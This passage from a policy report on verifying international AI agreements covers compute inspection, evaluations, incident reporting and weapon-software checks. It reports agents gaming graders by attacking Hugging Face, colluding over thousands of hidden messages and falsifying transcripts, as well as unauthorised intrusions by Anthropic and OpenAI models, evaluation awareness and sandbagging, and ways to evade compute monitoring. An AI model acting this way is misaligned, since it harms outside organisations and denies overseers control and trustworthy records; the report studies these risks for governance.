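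### Limits on links between chips

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical on clusters declared for inference only. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones to the outside. Users could still send questions and receive text, but training across many groups would be difficult because the groups would have to keep exchanging weight updates over the slow connections.

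Suppose each chip produces roughly 2,000 tokens a second and sending each token takes roughly 200 bytes, including overhead. A group then needs a link of about 50 megabytes a second. An uncompressed update for a trillion-parameter model, at 2 terabytes, would take about 11 hours to send over this link. The groups could complete about 60 exchanges in 29 days, while a large training run normally involves many thousands.

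Inspectors would need to know how the cluster is wired and check that nobody adds a cable, but they would not need the developer's code. Scher and Thiergart think that minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough. That makes the limit one of the more practical technical measures, although they describe it only as a proposal. The limit doesn't stop a group from training a smaller model on its own. Developers can also compress the updates or exchange them less often.

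### Reaching a judgement

By the end, the secretariat has an inventory, a declaration, sealed records, test results and an estimate of unexplained chip time, which will rarely match perfectly. A cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 48 hardware failures a day at the rate that Cankaya and colleagues derive from Meta's training of Llama 3, and any of them could explain a missing checkpoint. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification. If this fails, the verifier could investigate a specific question, demand closer monitoring, ask for a temporary pause of the cluster or impose a partial penalty.

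The timing of the judgement also matters. Daley warns that a system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". If inspectors spread their 300 tests evenly over four weeks, they will have done 75 by the end of the first week. If 1 per cent of records are false, they will have only about a 53 per cent chance of having found one by then. Finishing all 300 tests in the first week would take about 12,400 trusted chips instead of 3,000, and would cover only the records sealed by then. Governments would have to decide how much an early answer is worth.

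If the check finds no discrepancies, the developer probably carried out the training run it declared. To examine whether the resulting model is dangerous, inspectors have to test the model itself.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that known clusters did no other large-scale work, and that there are no large hidden clusters. A cheater will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst, so Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

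| Layer | Evidence | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed certificates of what the chips ran | Basic versions on sale; protection against a state still needs research |
| Network monitors | Data passing between chips or servers | Designs and components; analysis unsolved |
| Power and other physical sensors, with partial re-running | Chip activity and repeated segments | Coarse metering available; precise accounting unsolved |
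| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Could start soon; effectiveness uncertain |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies and admissions | Could start soon; effectiveness uncertain |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | In use for other agreements; hard for third parties to check |

If three layers of verification are independent and each misses a violation 30 per cent of the time, all three would miss it less than 3 per cent of the time. But the layers may be only partly independent, since the same state could put pressure on its chip designers, data centre operators and staff at once. The layers can also support one another, because tampering with chips requires people who might talk.

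Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but they expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until there is substantial progress. Funding has been small for a task of this size. Funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on secure devices that would sit beside AI chips, and announced a further $2–10 million in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more generally.

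*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, finds that AI verification "may be workable". The challenges it lists include the trade-off between transparency and security, and the difficulty of proving that something did not happen. Scher and Thiergart are somewhat more confident. They think governments could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, provided they had the political will to accept physical inspections in place of unfinished technology. Most of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research. Ansari similarly finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

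Some engineers are trying to shorten the wait by adding equipment to existing data centres. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system of this kind for use between rival states, though it is a working draft with an open invitation for readers to find mistakes. A government that wanted to check a declared run in 2026 could count chips, install cameras and meters, examine billing records and interview staff, but it could not yet rely on an automatic system that had withstood attacks by another state.

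### Thresholds that lose their meaning

A FLOP threshold is a proxy for what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, then after three years a developer could achieve with 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP what used to take 10^26. The run would take 12,500 of the older chips 29 days, and the developer would no longer have to declare it. Meanwhile, according to Ansari, the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more commercial runs, but it may miss some smaller runs that produce models with the abilities that originally worried governments.

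Governments could lower the threshold, but more companies would then fall under the rule and the cost would rise. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a lower threshold would not by itself weaken monitoring at declared sites, because inspectors monitor each chip individually. In their analysis, as the threshold falls, the search for hidden sites fails before monitoring at declared sites does.

Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can keep a particular AI ability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way to learn about the newest abilities early and prepare defences before others acquire them. This works well for an agreement meant to give early warning, which only has to follow the largest training runs, but it is a serious concession for a permanent ban, which would become harder to enforce every year.

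### Runs spread over sites or moved to later stages

A developer could divide the declared run among twenty sites with 5,000 chips each. Every site would draw about 7 megawatts, and none would look large enough to host a 10^26 FLOP run. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, because a state that wanted to break an agreement would have good reason to spread the work out.

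The registry partly solves this problem. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that distributed training is less efficient, so it needs more chips in total and is harder to hide from a registry that covers most chips. If all twenty sites are in the registry, inspectors can add up their unexplained chip time. This works only if the rule counts all the computing that goes into a model, rather than the computing at each site. It becomes less reliable if the sites belong to different companies or countries, or if developers learn to combine registered chips with older, untracked ones.

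Moving the work to later stages of development is harder to counter. Reinforcement learning alternates between generating answers, which is inference, and updating the weights, which is training. Much of this work could therefore resemble ordinary use of the model, and link limits that allow inference would also allow the answer generation. Daley adds that training compute can't be a permanent measure of capability, because letting a finished model compute for longer can also add abilities.

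Inspectors can apply some of the same methods to inference. Baker and colleagues suggest repeating a random sample of a model's answers, and they think engineers can make inference exactly repeatable at low cost. An agreement could also require developers to declare all large uses of chips and add later training to a model's total, so inspectors would no longer have to decide where training ends. However, Baker and colleagues designed their system for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Smaller uses of a powerful model could fall within the margin of error, so a rule covering inference would probably work best for mass use.

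### Better assurance and greater exposure

Daley's main objection is that the trade-off between assurance and secrecy can become self-reinforcing. When one government limits what it discloses, politicians on the other side who oppose the agreement can cite the remaining uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which make the first government more afraid of spying. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because software that finds violations more easily can also extract more secrets from the same data.

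He takes an example from the talks on banning nuclear tests. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but how well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a complete ban emphasised the assumptions most favourable to a cheater, while supporters emphasised how difficult it would be to muffle a test. Similar arguments could arise over hidden messages in a model's answers or the exact utilisation of a chip.

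Systems that release only hashes or a pass-or-fail result respond directly to the fear of spying. Daley asks for a similar property, "filterability", which means that inspectors should be able to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what they collected and kept. He mentions research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he considers filterability against a hostile state unproven. The gateway of Cankaya and colleagues supports his caution, because it is designed to protect the contents of the traffic but has not been tested in hardware.

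The declaration itself gives the place, size and date of the run, and no technical filter can hide these. In an agreement about warning, both governments have decided to exchange this information. Daley's objection is therefore more serious for the additional evidence, such as the layout of the network, the pattern of failures and the training code. Inspectors could check the size of a run without much of this evidence.

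Daley suggests that governments and companies start joint tests before negotiating positions harden, in short cycles that measure what a method detects and how much confidential information it reveals. Scientists spent two decades on similar work for the nuclear test ban's monitoring system, which is far too slow for AI. Tests could establish how often a check fails, and the sampling formula would then give the number of checks needed. Governments would still have to agree on how much cheating they could tolerate. They failed to do so in the 1963 test ban talks, where they could not settle on three or seven inspections.

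## What evaluators, records and staff can reveal during development

Inspectors can use power meters and chip registries to estimate how much computing a company did, but not to tell whether a model writes advertisements or selects targets. To judge what a model is for and what it can do, they need other evidence, such as training data, test results, records of accidents and the accounts of people who built it. Most of this evidence is more likely to reveal a developer's secrets than a count of its chips is.

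| Evidence | Access inspectors need | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and rewards | The data itself, or a search on secured computers | Data sources and mixture; classified material |
| Capability tests | Questions and answers; for deeper tests, the model's reasoning or weights | Unreleased abilities; the evaluator's own questions |
| Proof that the tested model is the one in use | Hashes of the weights at both times | Timing of updates |
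| Incident reports | Logs, transcripts and staff who can explain them | Security weaknesses; current experiments |
| Interviews | Private time with staff, on agreed questions | Potentially anything the person knows |
| Whistleblowing | A safe channel, and staff who know what their employer declared | The same, plus the informant's identity |

### Training data and rewards

Thomas Reinhold also proposed controls on the four components in his scheme for military AI. Inspectors would check a developer's account of its training data by training the model again from the declared data and comparing the results with the original's.

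Suppose a state declares that a drone's image model learned only from pictures of trucks and bridges. Inspectors train a second model on those pictures and show both models 1,000 new ones. Two training runs on the same data rarely produce identical weights, so the inspectors compare the models' answers. If both recognise about 95 per cent of the trucks, the declaration looks plausible. But if the original also recognises people and the second model can't, the state probably left some data out of its declaration.

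Repeating a training run might take a few hours for a small image model. A run of 10^26 FLOP is too large to repeat in full, and training data made up of general internet text would reveal little about the model's purpose anyway.

Post-training data reveals more about a developer's purpose, which is fairly clear if the developer rewards a model for ranking targets in satellite images. Some developers also write down how they want a model to behave. OpenAI publishes a "Model Spec" and Anthropic a "constitution" for Claude, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants Congress to require such disclosures. But these documents describe what the developer intends for its general model, and a defence ministry could tune its own copy differently.

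Developers are unlikely to hand over their training data. IFP suggests a narrower check, in which companies prove to one another that they do not train on certain dangerous data, such as research on making viruses more harmful. A secured computer could search the data and report only whether it found a match. This could work for a known list of documents, but nobody could list everything that might make a model useful to an army.

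### Tests at set points

An agreement could require tests after pre-training, before internal deployment, after each large round of post-training and before release. Baker and colleagues give the example of testing how much a model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the risk looked unmanageable, the developer would have to reduce it before deploying the model widely. They also warn that a model can meet a technical rule that fails to address the danger that worried governments.

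Outside evaluators usually have only "black box" access, which means they can question a model but not inspect its data, algorithms or weights (Harack, 2026, in *AI Verification*). METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, got more access in early 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited written reasoning, and shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

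METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" that would run inside these companies without human knowledge. METR published this in May, two months before something similar happened at OpenAI. Evaluators can evidently notice a risk before release, but a warning does not by itself stop a company from continuing.

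An evaluator's findings may not be published until after a model's release. On 28 September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out cyberattacks in simulations without authorisation. According to The Next Web, it did so in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. OpenAI may have known the result before it was published, but it had begun to release Astra 25 days before publication. An agreement meant to warn other governments would need a deadline for sharing such results.

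Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception by AI models, calls this "evaluation awareness" and describes it as a challenge for evaluators. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers should guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, and include safety margins when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

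A test result suggesting that a model is safe is weaker evidence than one showing that it is dangerous. A model that completes a dangerous task has the ability to do it, but a failure could mean inability, poor test design or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Evaluators with access to the model's reasoning can look for signs that it is treating the task as a test. With access to the weights, they can also train a copy to do its best on the task and see whether the score rises sharply. Both methods help, but they require the developer to reveal more.

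### Harm before release

In July 2026, agents from several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. At least one of the models was for internal use only. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged over 70,000 messages and files with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

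OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks, and the agents were looking for a way to pass anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. The agents were partly wrong about the scorer, since they expected a check on their methods that OpenAI had not built in. This is fairly direct evidence that models reason about how they will be graded, although here that reasoning led them to cheat rather than to hide an ability.

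Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If OpenAI had been required to report the attack within 72 hours of that discovery, the 72 hours would have begun only after the victim had gone public.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, in which three of its models, including Mythos 5, had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. According to Anadolu Agency, the incidents went back to April, and harmful code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. IFP describes the cases at Anthropic, and one at UK AISI, as less involved than OpenAI's. The UK case is notable because a government evaluator also had trouble containing a model. On 1 October, UK AISI published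 an update on security changes to its tests and the work that remained.

All of this happened during testing, so a rule that applied only from release would not have covered it. Most of the incidents came from hacking tests, which are riskier than most development work, and they do not show how often training a model causes harm. But an agreement would probably require capability tests, and it would have to include rules for running them safely.

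Reporting duties still have gaps. According to IFP, neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack. A bill introduced in Congress that month, the FRONTIER Act, would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including incidents from internal use. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would cover models used only inside the company.

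Even a report made promptly is only as reliable as the logs it is based on. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale. Sealing a log with a hash would not help if an agent had already altered it, so developers need to keep records where their models can't change them.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation also shows what outsiders can learn and how much they depend on the developer. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned only two days but invited them back after they questioned how it had assembled the data and noted that the data was incomplete. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

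OpenAI decided which dates and questions the investigation covered, and it could remove non-public information from the published report. METR's private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 to be published. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes a removal. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

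METR acknowledges that its investigators worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A government that relied on such a report to check on a rival would want evaluators who did not need the developer's goodwill.

The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's planned remedies, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out what OpenAI still had not disclosed. METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that these would examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. A narrower investigation could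 establish basic facts sooner than a full one, which could take weeks or months. A full investigation would require access to training records, which a company is likely to guard more closely than transcripts.

### Testing with both sides' secrets hidden

Evaluators also need to keep their questions private. A developer that sees them in advance can train the model to pass them, and questions about biological weapons may be dangerous in themselves. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how a 2024 pilot by OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic tried to protect both the evaluator's and the developer's material.

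The test ran on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud, inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that the computer's operator can't read. Anthropic and the institute each kept their material on their own servers and supplied a made-up stand-in with the same format. A researcher used the stand-ins to write the test code. Both organisations then reviewed the code and the rules on what could enter and leave the enclave and when the code could run. Services from Nvidia and Microsoft checked that the enclave was running the approved software. Once both parties had signed, their servers sent the encrypted model and questions to the enclave. The enclave returned the result to the researcher alone, then shut down and erased everything else.

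Approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the material, running the code and delivering the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent most of the time agreeing on what to run. Some participants wanted a simpler sign of security, like the padlock in a web browser.

The procedure hid the model's weights and the test questions, but not the test code or the model's architecture. Anthropic used GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, as the model to be protected, and the institute took its questions from five rows of a public biology data set. The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a procedure, but it did not show that the procedure could protect a valuable model.

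Google DeepMind went further in August 2026 by opening one of its own models to a double-blind evaluation. According to Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* names the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Singapore's AI safety institute and the industry group MLCommons supplied unpublished questions. This time both sides had something to protect, although "frontier-class" overstates the standing of a small model from the previous year. A rival government would probably object to running the test on Google's own cloud, as was done here.

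Harack argues that organisations could already use the 2024 approach at scale. That seems optimistic, since Trask and colleagues leave larger clusters to future research and warn that the timing of messages between chips could leak information. A test like OpenAI's, with tens of thousands of agents using tools, would be much harder to run inside an enclave than a list of questions. Harack also doubts that today's enclaves would withstand attacks by the United States or China. For state secrets, he suggests a neutral data centre that both governments oversee, where approved software would check data from earlier computations and release only the result.

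The same tools could help prove that the model in use is the one evaluators tested. The enclave computes a hash of the weights during the test, and chips with suitable security features later report the hash of whatever they load. Matching hashes show that the weights are the same. But any retraining, even a harmless correction, changes the hash, so a company that updates its model every week would need weekly retests or an agreed exemption for small changes. Comparing hashes also wouldn't detect new tools, instructions or filters around the model.

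### Staff as witnesses

Employees may know about work that their employer has not declared to inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff confidentially read some of what their employer has told the inspectors. An engineer who prepared data for a military customer would then notice if the declaration left that customer out. Staff would also meet inspectors regularly in person, and if everyone has to attend, a meeting does not mark anyone as an informer. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards could further encourage people to come forward.

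Large teams make secrets harder to keep. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99^287, or about 94 per cent. With a team of 20, it falls to 18 per cent. A state that planned to cheat would therefore pick a small group, vet its members and watch them. Their decisions to report would hardly be independent. AI could shrink the group further by taking over research work.

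Inspectors can interview staff even if no one comes forward. They ask several people the same questions and look for contradictions, though skilled liars could still escape detection. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to an agreed list so that staff do not reveal unrelated secrets. They mention better lie detectors only as a hypothetical and do not recommend developing them, since governments could easily abuse the technology.

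Legal protection for whistleblowers is improving in the United States. California's law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, and a bill in Congress would extend protection nationally. Such laws would help much less in a country that treats the programme itself as secret, where an informer could go to prison. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme only after leaving the country.

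Espionage also complicates the idea. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. IFP wants American agencies to gather more intelligence on the executives and research leaders of Chinese AI laboratories. A government that expects such attention will be reluctant to let its researchers meet foreign inspectors in private, because it can't easily tell whether a researcher is informing an inspector or a spy.

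### Calls to pace the frontier

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They believed their companies were close to fully automating AI research and that doing so would be dangerous. The letter shows that many insiders are willing to speak publicly, though signing with 1,300 colleagues is much safer than accusing one's employer alone.

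IFP finds some evidence for the first claim but considers the dangers harder to measure. Evidence is mixed on whether AI is already speeding up its own development. Anthropic's tests suggest that progress accelerated with its recent Mythos models, while independent tests by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August. Governments can't settle this without better access to what happens inside the companies.

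In an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies as a first step, followed by coordination within the industry and then between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Both companies signed the White House accord later that month.

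Embedded evaluators could learn how teams keep records and notice changes that a visitor would miss. If evaluators with access to the July tests had been on site, they might have found the agents' messages before the attack began, since the agents had been communicating for more than two days. But permanent access does not make evaluators independent. A company that can end the arrangement, choose what they see or edit what they publish has the same power over them as OpenAI had over METR. Even a government institute currently depends on companies' consent. UK AISI describes its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

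IFP would place government staff in AI companies to follow major research projects and internal deployments. The staff would come from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which IFP wants to have 184 employees and at least $84 million a year. IFP also asks companies to publish how they divide their computing between pre-training, reinforcement learning, experiments and serving customers, and how often people review the work they delegate to AI. It would keep these disclosures voluntary and require only those about risks, incidents and intended model behaviour.

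Under IFP's definition of "pacing", governments would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and chips to safety research or to wider use of existing models. Its total computing might not change, so a chip count could not show whether it had made this shift. Inspectors would need the company's internal records or people on site.

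IFP also proposes a contest in which teams run small clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching another team cheating. That would test these methods better than a cooperative pilot. IFP reports that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI.

### Foreign staff in military projects

An American company may accept American evaluators, but their reports would do little to reassure the Chinese government, which would have to take them on trust. Sending Chinese evaluators instead would revive the fear of spying that hampered the nuclear test-ban talks. Military projects are still harder to evaluate because, under the Pentagon's reported plan for training on classified material, even the companies' own employees would rarely see the data.

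Some proposals aim to protect secrets from foreign inspectors. Baker and colleagues consider physically isolating volunteer inspectors while they work, or using AI inspectors whose memory the two governments could erase afterwards. AI inspectors are an attractive idea, but the July investigation is a reason for caution. METR had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents because the transcripts were so long, and it called those agents "often-unreliable". Each government would also suspect the other of tampering with the AI inspector.

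Testing civilian models first might be more acceptable. Armed forces adapt many of their models from commercial ones, so testing the commercial version gives a rough minimum for what a military version could do. Such tests would not reveal what classified training added, or detect a model that a defence ministry built from scratch.

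## Checking AI systems after deployment

Where a model runs largely determines what inspectors can check after deployment. In a data centre, the operator can record every request and answer. A model on a drone or in a command post leaves few records that a rival government will ever see, and its owner can change the software in the field.

### Confirming which model is running

People who use a model over the internet see only its answers. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for proving which model produced an answer, lists changes that customers would hardly notice. To save money, a company could substitute a smaller model, store the weights less precisely, skip some of the network's layers or reuse an old answer to a similar question. A state bound by an agreement might instead want to run a version without safeguards, or one that evaluators had never tested.

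Inspectors could start by comparing hashes of a model's weights, and evaluators could use the same method to check whether the model they tested is the one in use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or control models in use. The hardware for comparing hashes is already on sale, but in May 2026 none of the four large providers in the review (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) offered this check through its ordinary model service. Ansari thinks they could add it within two or three years.

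Inspectors could also repeat a random sample of the work, as they would for a training run. The operator seals a record of each request and answer, along with a hash of one intermediate result, and inspectors compare their own results with that record. Until recently, small differences in rounding made this comparison inexact, so some cheating was harder to detect. AI chips add up thousands of numbers, in an order that depends on the software and on how many requests the chip is handling at once, and the order affects the rounding. If a computer keeps only three digits, for example, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but adding the two small numbers first gives 101.

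According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), these differences are mostly predictable. On Nvidia chips, the same model and input gave bit-for-bit identical results whenever the conditions were the same. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. An operator therefore has to record the chip type, exact weights, software versions, number of requests in each batch and how it divided the model among chips. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on ordinary processors, so inspectors might not need the same chips as the operator. He tested it mainly on parts of a small model, and it does not yet handle the "mixture of experts" design of most leading models, which uses only some of a model's parameters for each token.

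By the same arithmetic as for training records, a modest check of 3,200 random samples would very probably expose an operator that misreported 0.1 per cent of its records. Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of server processors could do this work, however large the operator is. But a small share of a large service can still be a lot of activity. If a service that handles a billion requests a day misreported 10,000 of them, which may be plenty for a military planning staff, the same 3,200 samples would have only about a 3 per cent chance of catching it.

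Repeating the work also requires the model's weights. *DiFR* (2025), which describes a related method, points out that outsiders can check only open models this way. To check closed models, inspectors would need a trusted cluster that keeps the weights secret, or a method that reveals less. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a scheme in which the provider records the values that pass between blocks of the network, and the checker recomputes a chosen block inside protected hardware.

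Cryptographic proofs could avoid the need to share weights, but existing methods are slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that they take hundreds of seconds per request for models with billions of parameters. It proposes a faster method, in which the operator seals a record of the computation and reveals only a few randomly chosen parts. This takes milliseconds but provides only statistical evidence.

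Most of these tools were designed for customers who suspect a company of delivering less than it promised. *FlashProve-Next* offers proof that a provider has a computation consistent with the named model, but not of which chip ran it. That may satisfy a customer, but an inspector also needs to know whether the operator ran a forbidden model on other chips. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doubts that industry tools will protect secrets as well as states demand in arms control.

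### What usage records show

Providers already keep detailed records because they charge by use. According to Ansari, these records can include the number of input and output tokens, the tokens a model uses for reasoning before it answers, the customer's account and the region that handled the request. Inspectors could use them to learn that a defence ministry's use of a model had tripled in the week before an offensive, or that an account in an embargoed country was using it heavily.

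They could not easily learn why. The content of the requests would help, but providers often delete it. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets approved customers opt out of storage, while Google's standard period is 90 days. Even the full text can be ambiguous. A request to rank the bridges in a region by importance could come from a relief agency or from officers choosing what to bomb. The records also don't show what anyone did with the answer. They list the region where the provider routed the request, but that doesn't prove where the chips are.

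A state can also hide its use by spreading requests over many accounts, or by running the model on a classified network where the developer sees no records. Ansari finds that 15 of the 20 mechanisms in the review rely on technology that providers already use, but rates none of them as adequate against a capable state that operates the model itself and so controls both the computers and the logs.

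Monitoring the requests people send to a model also intrudes on the privacy of ordinary users in a way that monitoring training runs does not. Inspectors might therefore ask for each customer's monthly usage totals, and for the text of requests only after an incident. These records would help them reconstruct what happened, but would rarely prove that a government had never used a model for a forbidden purpose.

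### Inspecting weapons and command systems

For fielded weapons, Lamberth and Scharre consider intrusive inspection, limits on visible physical features and rules on observable behaviour.

An intrusive inspection examines the weapon's software. Suppose a treaty requires a person to approve every strike by an armed drone. An air force would be unlikely to let foreign inspectors read all of the drone's code, and the inspectors might not understand it anyway. Mittelsteadt (2021), in a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes that engineers make the weapon-release system a "verification zone" open to inspectors and keep the rest of the drone closed. Inspectors would then trace every route by which a command to fire could reach that system. If a command could come from a closed part of the drone, they would have to assume that AI could send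 it. If commands could come only from the operator's radio link, they would follow the link to the ground station, since a computer there could also give the order.

A "checkpoint" would make this easier. This small program screens commands to the weapon-release system and accepts only those from approved sources. It could let the navigation software send a target's coordinates but block it from sending an order to fire.

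Inspectors could also look for AI chips near the weapon. This reveals less of the weapon's design, but Mittelsteadt acknowledges that an ordinary processor may be enough to run the AI in a small drone. Many ordinary processors now also include circuits for AI, so finding such circuits is weak evidence that a weapon uses AI.

These checks work less well for a planning tool, which has no weapon attached. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) point out that systems that advise commanders can shape lethal decisions without carrying them out. An inspector could confirm that such a tool can't fire anything, but couldn't confirm that an officer who approved a list of 50 targets had examined any of them.

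The second route is to ban a whole category of weapon, so that inspectors don't have to examine software. An autonomous drone can look exactly like one that a person flies by remote control. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that governments worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones. Anyone who saw one would then have evidence of a breach. Several Cold War treaties took the same approach, banning whole classes of missiles because it was hard to check which ones carried nuclear warheads.

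The ban would also take away armed forces' non-autonomous drones, which nobody was worried about. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Russia's Lancet, Turkey's Kargu and Ukraine's Saker Scout among the drones with AI features already in service. Countries that fight with small drones every day are very unlikely to give them all up to get rid of the autonomous ones. The ban would also be easy to break in a crisis, because a soldier can attach a grenade to a commercial drone.

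Rules can govern how a system behaves without restricting its hardware or software. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of autonomous warships, which could be required to follow rules near other vessels and signal clearly before using force. A nearby crew could see a violation without knowing anything about the algorithm. This seems the most practical of the three routes for ships in peacetime, but it can't cover uses that outsiders can't observe, such as AI in nuclear command. Good behaviour in one setting is also limited evidence of good behaviour in another. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how a targeting model trained in forests could misidentify vehicles in a desert. A ship that has behaved well in calm traffic may be just as unreliable in battle.

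### Software that changes after the inspectors leave

A drone could pass an inspection in the morning and receive forbidden software in the afternoon. Lamberth and Scharre consider this the main weakness of intrusive inspections, since updating software is far quicker than building another missile. An update could also make a compliant system break rules on how it may behave.

Mittelsteadt quotes a standard from Paul Nitze, a senior American arms control official, who thought verification should detect a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond. Occasional inspections can meet this standard for missiles because building a militarily significant number takes a long time, but they probably can't meet it for software that an army can send to its whole drone fleet overnight.

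One answer is to monitor the software continuously. A device on the weapon could regularly compute a hash of the code and transmit it to inspectors, who could detect any change without seeing the code. But most changes would be innocent. A drone unit that updated its software every week to get around enemy jamming would trigger an alert every week. Lamberth and Scharre also worry that other states might mistake an update on the eve of a conflict for a violation. Commanders would have a more basic objection, which is that the device's transmissions could give away the weapon's position.

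Mittelsteadt also proposes monitoring the faint electromagnetic radiation that computers emit while they run code. A sensor would be trained on the weapon's usual pattern and would report anything unfamiliar, without reading the code. In research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. On a real weapon, wear in the chips, power lines and radar jamming could all disturb the readings. More fundamentally, the method may miss changes to an AI model. Replacing one set of weights with another of the same size leaves the sequence of operations almost unchanged, so the radiation might look much the same.

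Inspectors could also keep a copy of the code, scrambled so that it still runs but nobody can read it, and compare it with the weapon's code on each visit. But when Mittelsteadt wrote, DARPA estimated that breaking the best scrambling methods took about a day.

The most durable solution is to build the code into hardware, for example by storing it in memory that nobody can rewrite. But an army that found a flaw in the code would then have to replace a part in every weapon, possibly during a war. Building only the checkpoint into hardware would reduce this problem, because the checkpoint is small and the army could keep updating everything else. Inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody had replaced the part or run a wire around it.

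This combination looks like the best available design for checking compliance with a rule that a person must approve each strike, but it is still only a proposal. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that the subsystems of today's weapons are often too interconnected to separate this way, that a checkpoint could slow the weapon down and that greater openness makes hacking easier. He expects states to introduce such changes gradually, in new weapons. Carrying out an arms control agreement can take decades; the United States, for example, joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and finished destroying its stockpile in 2023.

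### How inspectors told two missiles apart

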